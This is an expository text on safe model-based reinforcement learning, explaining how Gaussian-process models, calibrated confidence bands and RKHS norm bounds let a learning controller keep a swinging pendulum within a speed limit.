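# Calibrated Confidence Sets over Unknown Dynamics in Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

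## Learning to control a system whose dynamics are unknown

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses its experience to build a model of the system it acts on, then uses that model to plan. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit the agent must respect, such as keeping a robot arm from hitting the person beside it or keeping a car on the road. Respecting the limit is hardest during learning, when the model is still partly wrong.

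One approach is to keep the set of all models that the data have not yet ruled out, and to act only in ways that are safe under every one of them. If the set contains the true system, the agent's behaviour is safe on that system too. Researchers have proved theorems based on this idea for Gaussian processes, including bounds on how many attempts the agent needs. These theorems do not apply to neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

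### A pendulum with a speed limit

An agent controls a small motor at the pivot of a pendulum. It has to swing the pendulum up and hold it upright while keeping the pendulum's speed below 6 radians per second, a little under one revolution per second. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses this task to test a safe learning algorithm of the same name. A weight on a one-metre rod needs about 6.3 radians per second at the bottom to coast to the top, so under this limit the motor has to push on the way up. The agent starts without knowing the weight, the friction or the strength of the motor.

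The *state* $s_t$ at step $t$ consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity $\omega$. The *action* $a_t$ is the motor's torque $u$. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. The agent learns over $N$ *episodes* of $T$ steps each. In episode $n$ it runs one policy $\pi_n$ throughout. It then adds the recorded transitions to its data, updates its model and picks the next policy.

At each step the agent receives a *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a *cost* $c(s_t,a_t)$. As and colleagues chose

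$$r = -(\Delta\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.02\,u^2), \qquad c = \max(|\omega| - 6,\ 0),$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the angle still missing to upright. The cost is zero below the speed limit, and above it equals the excess speed. The agent knows both functions. What it does not know is the function $f^*$ in

$$s_{t+1} = f^*(s_t, a_t) + w_t .$$

These are the *true dynamics*. The function $f^*$ gives the expected next state, and $w_t$ is random noise, here Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. We write $z = (s,a)$ for a state-action pair.

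For any policy $\pi$ and any candidate dynamics $f$, let $J_r(\pi,f)$ be the expected total reward over an episode and $J_c(\pi,f)$ the expected total cost:

$$J_c(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest $J_r(\pi,f^*)$ among those with $J_c(\pi,f^*) \le d$, where $d$ is a fixed budget. Textbooks call this a constrained Markov decision process. Safe exploration asks for more, namely

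$$J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n = 1,\dots,N.$$

Many algorithms for constrained problems satisfy the limit only once they have finished learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows an agent to perform poorly while it learns but requires it to stay safe throughout. The paper also gives a reason for keeping cost separate from reward. If the designer only subtracted a penalty for speeding from the reward, a policy that swings up fast enough could gain more reward than it lost to the penalty.

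The budget applies only to an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still sometimes exceed the speed limit. With $d = 0.1$, a policy is within budget if it exceeds the limit only in one episode out of ten, by 1 radian per second for a single step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls such methods unsuitable for highly safety-critical domains for this reason. The alternative is to constrain every state, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) does for systems without noise. In that setting, the agent cannot escape a violation by halting the experiment just before it happens. For example, once the pendulum is falling fast from the top, a weak motor cannot keep it below the limit, so the mistake occurs several steps before the violation.

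With Gaussian noise, though, no policy can guarantee staying below 6 at every step, because a large enough disturbance always has some small probability. A budget of exactly zero, which As and colleagues set for their pendulum, therefore cannot be met in theory. We use $d = 0.1$ from here on.

### Noise and ignorance

The agent cannot predict the next state exactly, for two reasons. The noise $w_t$ creates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which would remain even if the agent knew $f^*$ perfectly. Not knowing $f^*$ creates *epistemic* uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone about to toss a coin is unsure whether it will land heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can remove that uncertainty by looking up the word.

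A planner has to treat noise and ignorance about $f^*$ differently. Noise is part of the system, so a good policy leaves room for it in every episode. Ignorance about $f^*$ calls for wide margins at first and narrower ones later, and it is also a reason to collect data. The agent therefore needs a model that quantifies the two separately.

### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process does this with explicit formulas. It is a probability distribution over functions. By the definition that Broderick (2026) takes from Rasmussen and Williams's textbook, the values of the function at any finite number of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. To specify one, the user supplies a mean, often zero, and a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which is the covariance between the function's values at $z$ and at $z'$. The kernel works as a measure of similarity. Where $k(z,z')$ is large, learning the value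 at $z$ says a lot about the value at $z'$, and where it is zero it says nothing. The usual choice, according to Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, is the squared-exponential kernel

$$k(z,z') = \lambda \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\eta}\Big),$$

under which similarity fades smoothly with distance, at a rate that $\eta$ sets.

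A single observation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the unknown function is the change in the pendulum's speed over one step. Before seeing any data, the agent expects no change, with a standard deviation of 1 because $k(z,z)=1$ everywhere. The noise variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The agent tries one pair $z_1$ and measures a rise of 0.5.

That measurement has variance $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$, the prior variance of the function plus the noise variance. Another pair $z$ might have similarity $k(z,z_1)=0.8$, which under a squared-exponential kernel with $\lambda = 1$ means a distance of about two thirds of $\sqrt{\eta}$. Conditioning one Gaussian variable on another scales the measurement by the covariance divided by the measurement's variance, so the new mean at $z$ is $\frac{0.8}{1.01}\times 0.5 = 0.396$. The variance at $z$ falls by $\frac{0.8^2}{1.01} = 0.634$, from 1 to 0.366, which is a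 standard deviation of 0.61. At $z_1$ itself the covariance is 1, so the mean is $\frac{1}{1.01}\times 0.5 = 0.495$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 - 1/1.01} = 0.10$. The mean is slightly below the measured 0.5 because part of the measurement may be noise.

With many observations the same rule takes matrix form. Each coordinate $j$ of the state gets its own Gaussian process, so the pendulum needs one for the angle and one for the speed. After $n$ episodes the agent has $nT$ observed pairs. Let $K_n$ be the matrix of kernel values between them, $k_n(z)$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new pair $z$, and $y_{n,j}$ the vector of observed outcomes in coordinate $j$. Then

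$$\mu_{n,j}(z) = k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_{n,j},$$

$$\sigma_{n,j}^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

The *posterior mean* $\mu_n$ is the agent's best guess of $f^*$, and the *posterior standard deviation* $\sigma_n$ measures its epistemic uncertainty. If the designer has a rough model from physics or a simulator, the agent can subtract that model's predictions from the data, apply the formula to what is left, and add the predictions back. The example did this with the crude prediction that the speed does not change.

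The second formula does not contain the outcomes $y_{n,j}$, so the model's uncertainty at $z$ depends on where the agent has been, not on what it observed there. The agent can therefore calculate in advance how much a planned visit would reduce that uncertainty. Noise affects $\sigma_n$ only through the data, so the predictive variance of the next measured state is $\sigma_n^2$ plus the noise variance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the noise variance the aleatoric part and $\sigma_n^2$ the epistemic part. At $z_1$ the two parts are about equal, at 0.0100 and 0.0099. At the pair with similarity 0.8 they are 0.01 and 0.366, so nearly all of the uncertainty there is epistemic.

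Repeating the measurement at $z_1$ a hundred times does little for that ignorance:

| Similarity to $z_1$ | Mean after one observation | $\sigma_n$ after one observation | $\sigma_n$ after 100 observations at $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.396 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but the table shows that this depends on which data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an extreme case, in which all training examples come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label at a second place equals a hidden bit. The bit stays unknown however much data is collected from the first place, although a single label from the second would reveal it. An agent with a safety limit faces a milder form of this problem, because it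 cannot freely collect data near 6 radians per second, where the pendulum's behaviour matters most for safety.

The time needed to compute the formulas grows with the cube of the number of observations, so plain Gaussian processes are too slow for large problems such as control from camera images. The usual substitute is an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same data from different random initial weights. The average of their predictions replaces $\mu_n$, and the spread of those predictions replaces $\sigma_n$.

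### Planning with the mean model alone

The simplest way to use such a model would be to assume $\mu_n$ is correct and choose the policy with the highest reward among those whose predicted cost is within $d$. Suppose the pendulum is turning at 5.5 radians per second and the planner evaluates a torque at the pair with similarity 0.8. The mean model predicts that the speed will rise by 0.396, to 5.90. With noise included, the expected cost of this step is about 0.008, well within the budget of 0.1.

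But $\sigma_n$ at that pair is 0.61. If $f^*$ lies one standard deviation above the mean, the speed is 6.50, and this one step incurs a cost of about 0.50, five times the budget for the whole episode. Under the posterior, the probability that the speed exceeds 6 is about 43 percent. A planner that uses only the mean model cannot detect this risk, because the mean prediction would be the same if $\sigma_n$ were 0.01.

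Planning also makes the model's errors worse than random ones. Fast swings bring the pendulum up sooner, so the plans with the highest predicted reward tend to run close to the speed limit. Among these, the search tends to select plans whose speed the mean model underestimates, because they pass the safety check while equally fast plans with accurate predictions fail it.

Experiments support this. As and colleagues ran their algorithm for ten episodes on the pendulum and on a cart-pole, a cart that must balance a pole while staying near the middle of its track. They compared it with a version that planned with $\mu_n$ only. The full algorithm, which also checks the cost under unfavourable models, incurred no cost during learning, but the mean-only version did. The full algorithm's caution left it with a lower final reward. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues,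 2026), which shares two authors with the ActSafe paper, repeated the comparison with its own algorithm. Constraining only the mean model again led to violations on both tasks. Both systems are small and simulated, but they are a favourable case for the mean model because they have few dimensions and a Gaussian process fits them well.

### Why some assumption has to come first

If the agent assumes nothing about $f^*$ and checks each policy against every model consistent with its data, no policy passes. Even the most cautious policy, leaving the motor off, fails. Unless the agent has already tried that action in exactly the same state, some function fits all of its data and also sends the pendulum to 20 radians per second from there. More data do not help, because angle and speed vary continuously and the pendulum practically never returns to exactly the same state. Hüllermeier and Waegeman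 describe the general problem: a learner that starts with every possible prior belief and updates each one on the data ends up with essentially the same set. Vignola and colleagues conclude that, in control, no policy can be certified without structural assumptions on the dynamics.

The model uses the kernel to generalise from pairs that the agent has tried to pairs that it has not, and the result depends heavily on the choice of kernel. With a wider kernel that raised the similarity in the example from 0.8 to 0.99, the same measurement would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.17 instead of 0.61. Designers usually set $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$ by maximising the probability of the observed data, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can get stuck in local optima and is sensitive to where it starts. A kernel that is too wide yields a model that is confident and wrong,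 so the safety theorems explicitly assume a bound on the roughness of $f^*$, measured by the norm associated with the kernel.

Even with a suitable kernel, the agent knows very little before its first episode, since $\sigma_0$ equals 1 everywhere in the example. It therefore also needs a *safe seed*, at least one policy known in advance to be safe. As and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. What this requires depends on the system. In the experiments of Vignola and colleagues, the cart-pole needed previously recorded data to start safely, while the pendulum needed none.

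## Sets of plausible models and what it means for them to be calibrated

To check a policy against every model that the data have not ruled out, the agent has to combine the posterior mean $\mu_n$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$ into a set. The usual choice is a band around the mean. After episode $n$, the *plausible set* $\mathcal{M}_n$ contains every function $f$ with

$$|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)\quad\text{for every pair } z \text{ and every coordinate } j.$$

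The *width factor* $\beta_n(\delta)$ is the same across the whole band, but the band is narrow where the agent has data and wide where it has none. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the band misses $f^*$, for example 0.05. A smaller $\delta$ requires a wider band.

With $\beta_n = 2$ and the single measurement in the pendulum example, the band for the change in speed runs from 0.30 to 0.69 at the measured pair $z_1$, and from −0.81 to 1.61 at the pair with similarity 0.8. If the pendulum turns at 5.5 radians per second at the second pair, its speed one step later could be anywhere between 4.69 and 7.11. The mean model predicted 5.90.

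The pendulum has two coordinates, so at each $z$ the band is a rectangle, with one side for the next angle and one for the next speed. With more coordinates it becomes a box, which *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) calls a hypercube. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) instead bounds the sum of the errors over all coordinates by $\beta_n$ times the sum of the standard deviations. For two coordinates, this gives a diamond that contains the rectangle with the same $\beta_n$.

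The condition applies to each pair separately, so the set also contains functions that no pendulum would follow, such as one that jumps from the bottom edge of the band to the top between two neighbouring states. Each function in the set can be written as $f = \mu_n + \beta_n\sigma_n\eta$, where $\eta$ is a function with values between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) uses this form to turn the choice of a model into the choice of $\eta$.

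### Why some authors intersect the bands

A band can widen from one episode to the next. New data never increase $\sigma_n$, but $\beta_n$ usually grows with $n$. At a pair unlike anything the agent has tried, $\sigma_n$ stays at 1, so if $\beta_n$ rises from 2 to 2.2, the band widens from ±2 to ±2.2. The mean also moves, which can push one edge of the new band outside the old band. A policy that passed the safety check after episode 5 may then fail it after episode 6, even though nothing the agent observed suggests that the policy is unsafe.

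Intersecting each band with all earlier ones prevents this. Berkenkamp and colleagues do so because their analysis of exploration requires safe state-action pairs to remain safe. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason, noting that the intersection does not grow even if the uncertainty later does. Both papers intersect intervals for the quantity that determines safety, while Wendl and colleagues, like As and colleagues, intersect the sets of models themselves.

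Taking the intersection does not lower the probability that the guarantee holds, because $f^*$ lies in the intersection exactly when it lies in every band.

Intersecting also preserves what the agent knew at the start. Wendl and colleagues treat the first set, $\mathcal{M}_0$, as a formal description of prior knowledge, which could come from a simulator with a known maximum error. Suppose a simulator predicts a rise of 0.2 in the pendulum's speed at the pair with similarity 0.8 and is never off by more than 0.5. The change then lies between −0.3 and 0.7. Intersecting this range with the band from the data lowers the highest plausible speed from 7.11 to 6.2.

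The drawback is that the agent has to store every earlier band. In the practical version of their algorithm, As and colleagues keep only the latest one. The set of models in that band contains the intersection, so if the band is valid, a policy that is safe under every model in the set is still safe under $f^*$. However, the agent can no longer be sure that a policy it has approved will stay approved.

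An implementation that intersects the bands has to check that the intersection is not empty. If two bands don't overlap at some $z$, the intersection is empty and at least one of the bands missed $f^*$. Every policy trivially passes a test against all members of an empty set, so the program has to stop if the intersection is empty.

### Ellipsoids, posteriors and lists

A band restricts the model's predictions. An alternative is to restrict its parameters. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, write the dynamics as $f^*(z) = W^*\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features of the state and action and $W^*$ is an unknown matrix (or its infinite-dimensional counterpart). The centre of their set is $\overline{W}_n$, which minimises the squared prediction error on the data plus a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$ on large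 entries. Around it they keep all $W$ with

$$\big\|(W-\overline{W}_n)\,\Sigma_n^{1/2}\big\|_2 \le \rho_n, \qquad \Sigma_n = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(z_i)\phi(z_i)^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over all observed pairs and $\rho_n$ sets the size. This is an ellipsoid. It is short in directions that the data cover well and long in directions that they hardly cover.

An ellipsoid of parameters constrains the predictions at different state-action pairs jointly, whereas a band bounds each one separately. Suppose a torque $u$ changes the pendulum's speed by $wu$, where the motor's strength $w$ is the only unknown and the data place it between 0.4 and 0.6. A band with the same limits allows a motor whose unit torque adds 0.6 to the speed when it accelerates but removes only 0.4 when it brakes. No single value of $w$ produces both changes, so the parameter set excludes this motor. An agent that plans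 for the worst case in the band therefore gives up some reward to guard against a motor that cannot exist.

Every ellipsoid does fit inside some band. For any $W$ in it,

$$\|(W-\overline{W}_n)\phi(z)\| \le \rho_n\sqrt{\phi(z)^{\top}\Sigma_n^{-1}\phi(z)}.$$

With $\lambda=\sigma^2$ and the kernel $k(z,z')=\phi(z)^{\top}\phi(z')$, the square root equals $\sigma_n(z)/\sigma$, so a band with $\beta_n=\rho_n/\sigma$ contains every model in the ellipsoid. Planning is still hard with the ellipsoid, even though it is the smaller set. Kakade and colleagues note that finding the best combination of policy and model in the ellipsoid is NP-hard in general, and they assume a solver for this problem in their theorems. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause call the same search over a band intractable in general.

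A Bayesian posterior gives each model a weight instead of dividing models into plausible and implausible, but one can still extract a set from it. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) mentions the set of functions with high posterior probability as an example of a plausible set. Many algorithms instead use the posterior directly, by averaging over it or drawing one or more models from it. For the torque with similarity 0.8 at 5.5 radians per second, the choice changes the predicted cost of a single step by a factor of more than a hundred, when the budget for the entire episode is 0.1.

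| What the planner evaluates | Expected cost of the step |
|---|---|
| Mean model | 0.008 |
| Average over the posterior | 0.20 |
| Highest of five models drawn from the posterior, typically | 0.60 |
| Least favourable model in the band with $\beta_n=2$ | 1.11 |

Averaging over the models would rule out this torque. In general, though, a policy's low cost under some models can offset its high cost under others. Suppose the budget is 0.1, and a policy has cost 0 under models with 95 percent of the posterior weight and cost 1 under the rest. Its average cost would be 0.05, so it would be accepted. If one of the unfavourable models were true, its cost would be ten times the budget.

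Planning with a single draw, known as Thompson sampling, is a respected way to explore when there is no safety limit. When it is used as a safety check, its result depends on chance, since more than half of all draws predict a speed below 6 for this torque. Drawing an entire function from a Gaussian-process posterior over continuous states is also computationally intractable, as Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause point out.

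For camera images, As and colleagues replace the band with a finite list of plausible models, the members of a neural-network ensemble. The planner can find the worst case by trying every model on the list. However, the list almost certainly does not contain $f^*$, and its worst member may be milder than $f^*$. If five models were independent draws from the posterior, and $f^*$ behaved like a sixth, then by symmetry the true next speed at a given pair would exceed all five predictions with probability one sixth. Ensemble members may be less varied than independent draws.

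A planner can let an imaginary adversary pick a new network from the list at every step, or make it keep the same network for the whole episode. Rothfuss and colleagues tested both. Switching produces a harsher worst case, as with the motor that is strong only when it accelerates.

### The definition of an all-time calibrated model

None of these sets is of any use for safety unless $f^*$ is in it, or at least close to a member. For bands, the literature calls this property calibration. As and colleagues call a model *all-time well-calibrated* if

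$$\Pr\Big(|f^*_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)|\le\beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)\ \text{ for all } z,\ j \text{ and } n\ge 0\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause use the same condition. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) still call it very common and extend it to systems with an opponent, where it must also hold for every action of the opponent.

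The true dynamics $f^*$ are fixed in this statement. The randomness comes from the noise in the data and any random choices the agent makes. With $\delta=0.05$, if a laboratory repeated the whole learning process on the same pendulum many times, at least 95 percent of the runs would produce bands that contain $f^*$ at every input and throughout learning.

An ordinary confidence interval is for one pair $z$ chosen in advance. A planner searches through thousands of pairs and picks some of them because of what the model predicts there, so the band has to be right at all pairs simultaneously, including those the agent has never visited. With finitely many states, this can be proved with a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of the individual intervals. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a union bound to cover both components of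 its model, all time steps and all states. The number of states enters only through the square root of a logarithm. With $\delta=0.05$, going from 100 states to 10,000 widens the part of the bound that comes from noise by at most a quarter. The pendulum has infinitely many states, so the argument needs smoothness there.

The condition also has to hold in every coordinate. A correct band for the pendulum's speed does not help if the band for its angle is wrong, because gravity's effect on the speed depends on the angle, so an error in the angle soon causes an error in the speed. If the two bands each fail with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 0.10. To keep that chance at most 0.05, the designer can give each coordinate a risk of 0.025. For a robot with 30 coordinates, the risk for each would be 0.05/30.

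Coverage in every episode is hard to prove because the agent's data depend on its earlier bands. The agent uses the band after episode 1 to choose its policy for episode 2, and that policy determines which data shape the next band. Noise in early measurements therefore influences where later measurements are taken, so a proof cannot treat the data as a sample fixed in advance. Methods that do not update the model during use do not need to prove coverage for every episode. Rothfuss and colleagues evaluate a policy from one recorded data set and require the band to hold only for that data set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed model to correct a policy's unsafe actions, and it also requires only a single band. If the agent keeps learning, the statement has to cover all $n$ without an upper limit, which also allows the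 designer to add episodes later without redoing the calculation.

All of these requirements share a single $\delta$. They form one event, and on that event the rest of a safety proof involves no further chance of the model being wrong. If $f^*$ is in $\mathcal{M}_n$, then

$$J_c(\pi,f^*)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}J_c(\pi,f)$$

for every policy $\pi$, so keeping the right-hand side within the budget $d$ is enough. In the same way, all the intermediate results in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) hold with the same joint probability $1-\delta$ as its bound on the model's error. Adding more episodes or more theorems does not use up more of the risk.

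With a shared $\delta$ of 0.05, up to 5 percent of learning runs have no guarantee, and every episode in such a run could violate the limit. This is different from allowing 5 percent of episodes to be unsafe. A company that trains twenty robots separately with this $\delta$ should be prepared for one of them to have a wrong band.

The definition covers only one-step predictions, which Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause consider a practical advantage because nobody has to calibrate forecasts over many steps. It also concerns the expected next state, not the measured one, so a measurement outside the band does not refute the model, since noise may have put it there. Nor can measurements inside the band confirm the model at state-action pairs the agent has not tried. Authors therefore either prove calibration from assumptions about $f^*$ or assume it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain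 Model in Safe Exploration* assumes it and does not use probability. Its model assigns a set of possible next states to each state-action pair, and is well-calibrated if that set always contains the true next state.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Outside this literature, "calibrated" usually describes forecasts. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 90 percent of the days when it forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain. The corresponding test for a dynamics model is to hold back some transitions, compute a 90 percent interval for each next state, and count how many of the observed next states fall inside. A result close to 90 percent indicates how often the intervals are right over state-action pairs like those in the test, but not where they are wrong. For example, a model would also score 90 percent if its intervals were always right on 80 percent of the pairs and right half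 the time on the rest.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause write that neural networks are not calibrated in general but can be recalibrated to satisfy the formal condition. Rothfuss and colleagues rescaled their networks' uncertainty to fit held-out data, and they state that this does not guarantee formal calibration. They are right, because fitting held-out frequencies only controls an average, while the formal condition has to hold at every state-action pair.

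Bayesian coverage is an average over functions. Suppose $f^*$ is drawn from the agent's prior, and the agent then collects data and computes a 95 percent posterior interval at some state-action pair. If the noise model is also correct, the interval contains the true value with probability 0.95. This guarantee is useful for controlling many different systems that the prior describes well. But an agent that controls one pendulum has one $f^*$, and the coverage for that function may be very different from 0.95.

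The one-measurement example shows that the interval can cover a particular function far less than 95 percent of the time. Suppose the true function is 0 at $z_1$ and 2 at the pair with similarity 0.8. The agent measures something close to 0 at $z_1$, so its 95 percent interval at the other pair runs from about −1.19 to 1.19 and misses the true value in almost every repetition of the experiment. Under the prior, fewer than one in a thousand of the functions that are 0 at $z_1$ are at least 2 away from zero at the other pair. The 95 percent is thus an average over many functions that the interval almost always covers and a few that it almost never covers. Widening the interval into a band that holds at all pairs would not change this, as long as the probability is still an average over the prior.

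A guarantee that holds for every fixed function is stronger, because it still holds when averaged over any prior. Algorithms that use posteriors can also have such guarantees. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that draws a model from its posterior and plans with it, in a setting with finitely many states. For the analysis, the paper constructs a separate confidence set and proves that it contains the true model, whatever that model is. The proof uses a union bound over states, actions, coordinates and sample sizes, and does not need one over the possible models.

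Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the smoothness of $f^*$. Suppose the agent holds back 19 transitions from training, computes the model's error on each, and uses the largest error as the margin for its next prediction. If the new transition is exchangeable with the 19, meaning their order carries no information, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds the margin with probability at most 1 in 20, however poor the model is.

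That 95 percent is an average over future transitions and over the choice of the 19. A planner can rely on it for one prediction at a time, as long as new transitions come from the same source as the old ones. The purpose of planning is to change the policy, which breaks this condition. The shift can be large, and Rothfuss and colleagues note that recorded data may contain many samples from regions the new policy rarely visits and few or none from those it does visit. Conformal coverage is therefore better suited to monitoring a fixed policy than to searching for a new one.

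### Three hard cases

An infinitely wide band satisfies the definition with $\delta=0$, but it is useless because it contains every function, and no policy is safe under all of them. Infinite widths do occur in practice. Baumann and colleagues estimate unknown functions by averaging nearby measurements, and their interval is infinitely wide where there are none. Their agent can still extend what it knows at tested points to nearby ones, because it assumes a limit on how fast the functions change. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) requires in its definition that $\sigma_n$ stay below a fixed maximum. This rules out an infinite band if $\beta_n$ is finite, but a band of ±1,000 radians per second could still qualify. Calibration only makes a band valid. For the agent to learn anything, $\beta_n\sigma_n$ must also shrink where it collects data, which requires a separate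 proof.

A model can pass a calibration test and still mislead a planner if it is badly wrong on 1 percent of the state space. Suppose its 90 percent intervals have the right coverage elsewhere but never contain the true outcome in that region. In a test on 1,000 held-out transitions from all over the state space, about 89.1 percent would fall inside the intervals. The model would pass, because a result from that many transitions varies by about one percentage point by chance. If a planner then compares 500 candidate plans, each with a 1 percent chance of crossing the faulty region, about five will cross it. The planner is likely to favour those five if the model underestimates speeds there.

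The test would be even less informative for the pendulum, because a cautious agent avoids the region near 6 radians per second, so that region makes up a smaller share of the test set than of the state space. Exploration may also miss the error, because choosing pairs with large $\sigma_n$ does not direct the agent to a region where the model is wrong and $\sigma_n$ is small.

The formal definition rejects this model because it requires the band to contain $f^*$ at every pair. This is stricter than a safety check needs. If the band contained $f^*$ at every pair that a policy visits on the real system, some member of the band would agree with $f^*$ at all those pairs, and the worst-case cost over the band would still be at least as high as the true cost. A model that is wrong only at 40 radians per second would not harm an agent that never reaches that speed. But the agent cannot determine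 in advance which pairs a policy will visit without knowing $f^*$, and Gaussian noise gives every region a small probability of being visited. Requiring the band to contain $f^*$ everywhere avoids this circularity.

In the remaining case, the interval at each step is right with probability 0.95. If failures are independent, all the intervals in a 50-step episode hold with probability $0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$, so about 92 percent of episodes contain at least one wrong interval. Errors of a smooth function at neighbouring pairs are usually dependent, which can raise the joint probability. It would be 0.95 if all 50 intervals always held or failed together. Dependence can also lower the joint probability to 0. If 20 of the intervals each fail in 5 percent of episodes, and no two of them ever fail in the same episode, then some interval fails in every episode. Coverage of 0.95 at each step is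 therefore compatible with any joint coverage from 0 to 0.95.

The designer can divide the risk among the steps without knowing how the failures depend on each other. Giving each of the 50 steps a failure probability of 0.001 keeps the total to at most 0.05. For Gaussian errors, this means widening the intervals from 1.96 to 3.29 standard deviations, and for ten such episodes, with 500 steps in all, to 3.89. The intervals widen slowly as steps are added, but this method only works for a finite number of intervals. A band over continuous states consists of infinitely many, and an equal share of $\delta$ for each would be zero. A proof for the pendulum therefore has to use the assumed bound on the roughness of $f^*$, which relates the errors at neighbouring pairs.

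## Assuming a bounded norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space

Most safety theorems for Gaussian processes bound the roughness of $f^*$ by assuming that each of its coordinates belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates and has a norm in this space of at most a known number $B$. Below, $f$ stands for one coordinate, the change in the pendulum's speed over one step.

### Building the space from the kernel

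Hold one argument of the kernel fixed at a pair $z_1$ and let the other vary. The result, written $k(\cdot,z_1)$, is an ordinary function of state and action. With the squared-exponential kernel it is a smooth bump with its peak at $z_1$. Adding finitely many such functions with weights $\alpha_i$ gives

$$f(z)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(z,z_i).$$

The posterior mean always has this form. After the single measurement of 0.5 in the pendulum example, it was $0.495\,k(\cdot,z_1)$.

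To measure the size of these functions, define the inner product of two bumps as the kernel value between their centres, $\langle k(\cdot,z),k(\cdot,z')\rangle = k(z,z')$, and extend it to sums term by term. The squared norm of $f$ is then

$$\|f\|_k^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

Adding the limits of all sequences of sums that converge in this norm completes the space, which is the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of $k$. The name comes from what happens when we take the inner product of $f$ with a single bump:

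$$\langle f,k(\cdot,z)\rangle=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(z_i,z)=f(z).$$

The inner product reproduces the function's value at $z$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits that value:

$$|f(z)|=|\langle f,k(\cdot,z)\rangle|\le\|f\|_k\,\|k(\cdot,z)\|_k=\|f\|_k\sqrt{k(z,z)}\le B\sqrt{k(z,z)}.$$

This is a band that holds before the agent has any data. Its width factor is $B$, since $\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ is the prior standard deviation $\sigma_0(z)$. With $k(z,z)=1$ and $B=2$, no torque can change the pendulum's speed by more than 2 radians per second in one step. A smaller factor would not be valid for every function with norm at most $B$, because the function $B\,k(\cdot,z)$ has norm $B$ and takes the value $B$ at $z$. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) constructs a kernel for which every valid factor contains a term proportional to $B$, however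 many measurements the agent has made.

### A rough function between two neighbouring points

The bound also limits how sharply a function can change between neighbouring pairs. For example, two pairs $z_1$ and $z_2$ with similarity 0.95 are about a third of $\sqrt{\eta}$ apart under a squared-exponential kernel with $\lambda=1$. A torque might raise the pendulum's speed by 1 at both pairs, or raise it by 1 at $z_1$ and lower it by 1 at $z_2$. Many functions produce each pattern, so to tell whether $B$ excludes a pattern, we need the smallest norm among the functions that produce it.

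Among functions with given values at $z_1$ and $z_2$, the one with the smallest norm is a weighted sum of $k(\cdot,z_1)$ and $k(\cdot,z_2)$. Any other function with the same two values differs from this sum by some $g$ that is zero at $z_1$ and $z_2$. By the reproducing property, $g$ is orthogonal to both kernel functions, so adding $g$ to the sum increases the squared norm by $\|g\|_k^2$. Solving for the two weights gives a smallest squared norm of $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$, where $y$ contains the two values and $K$ is the kernel matrix.

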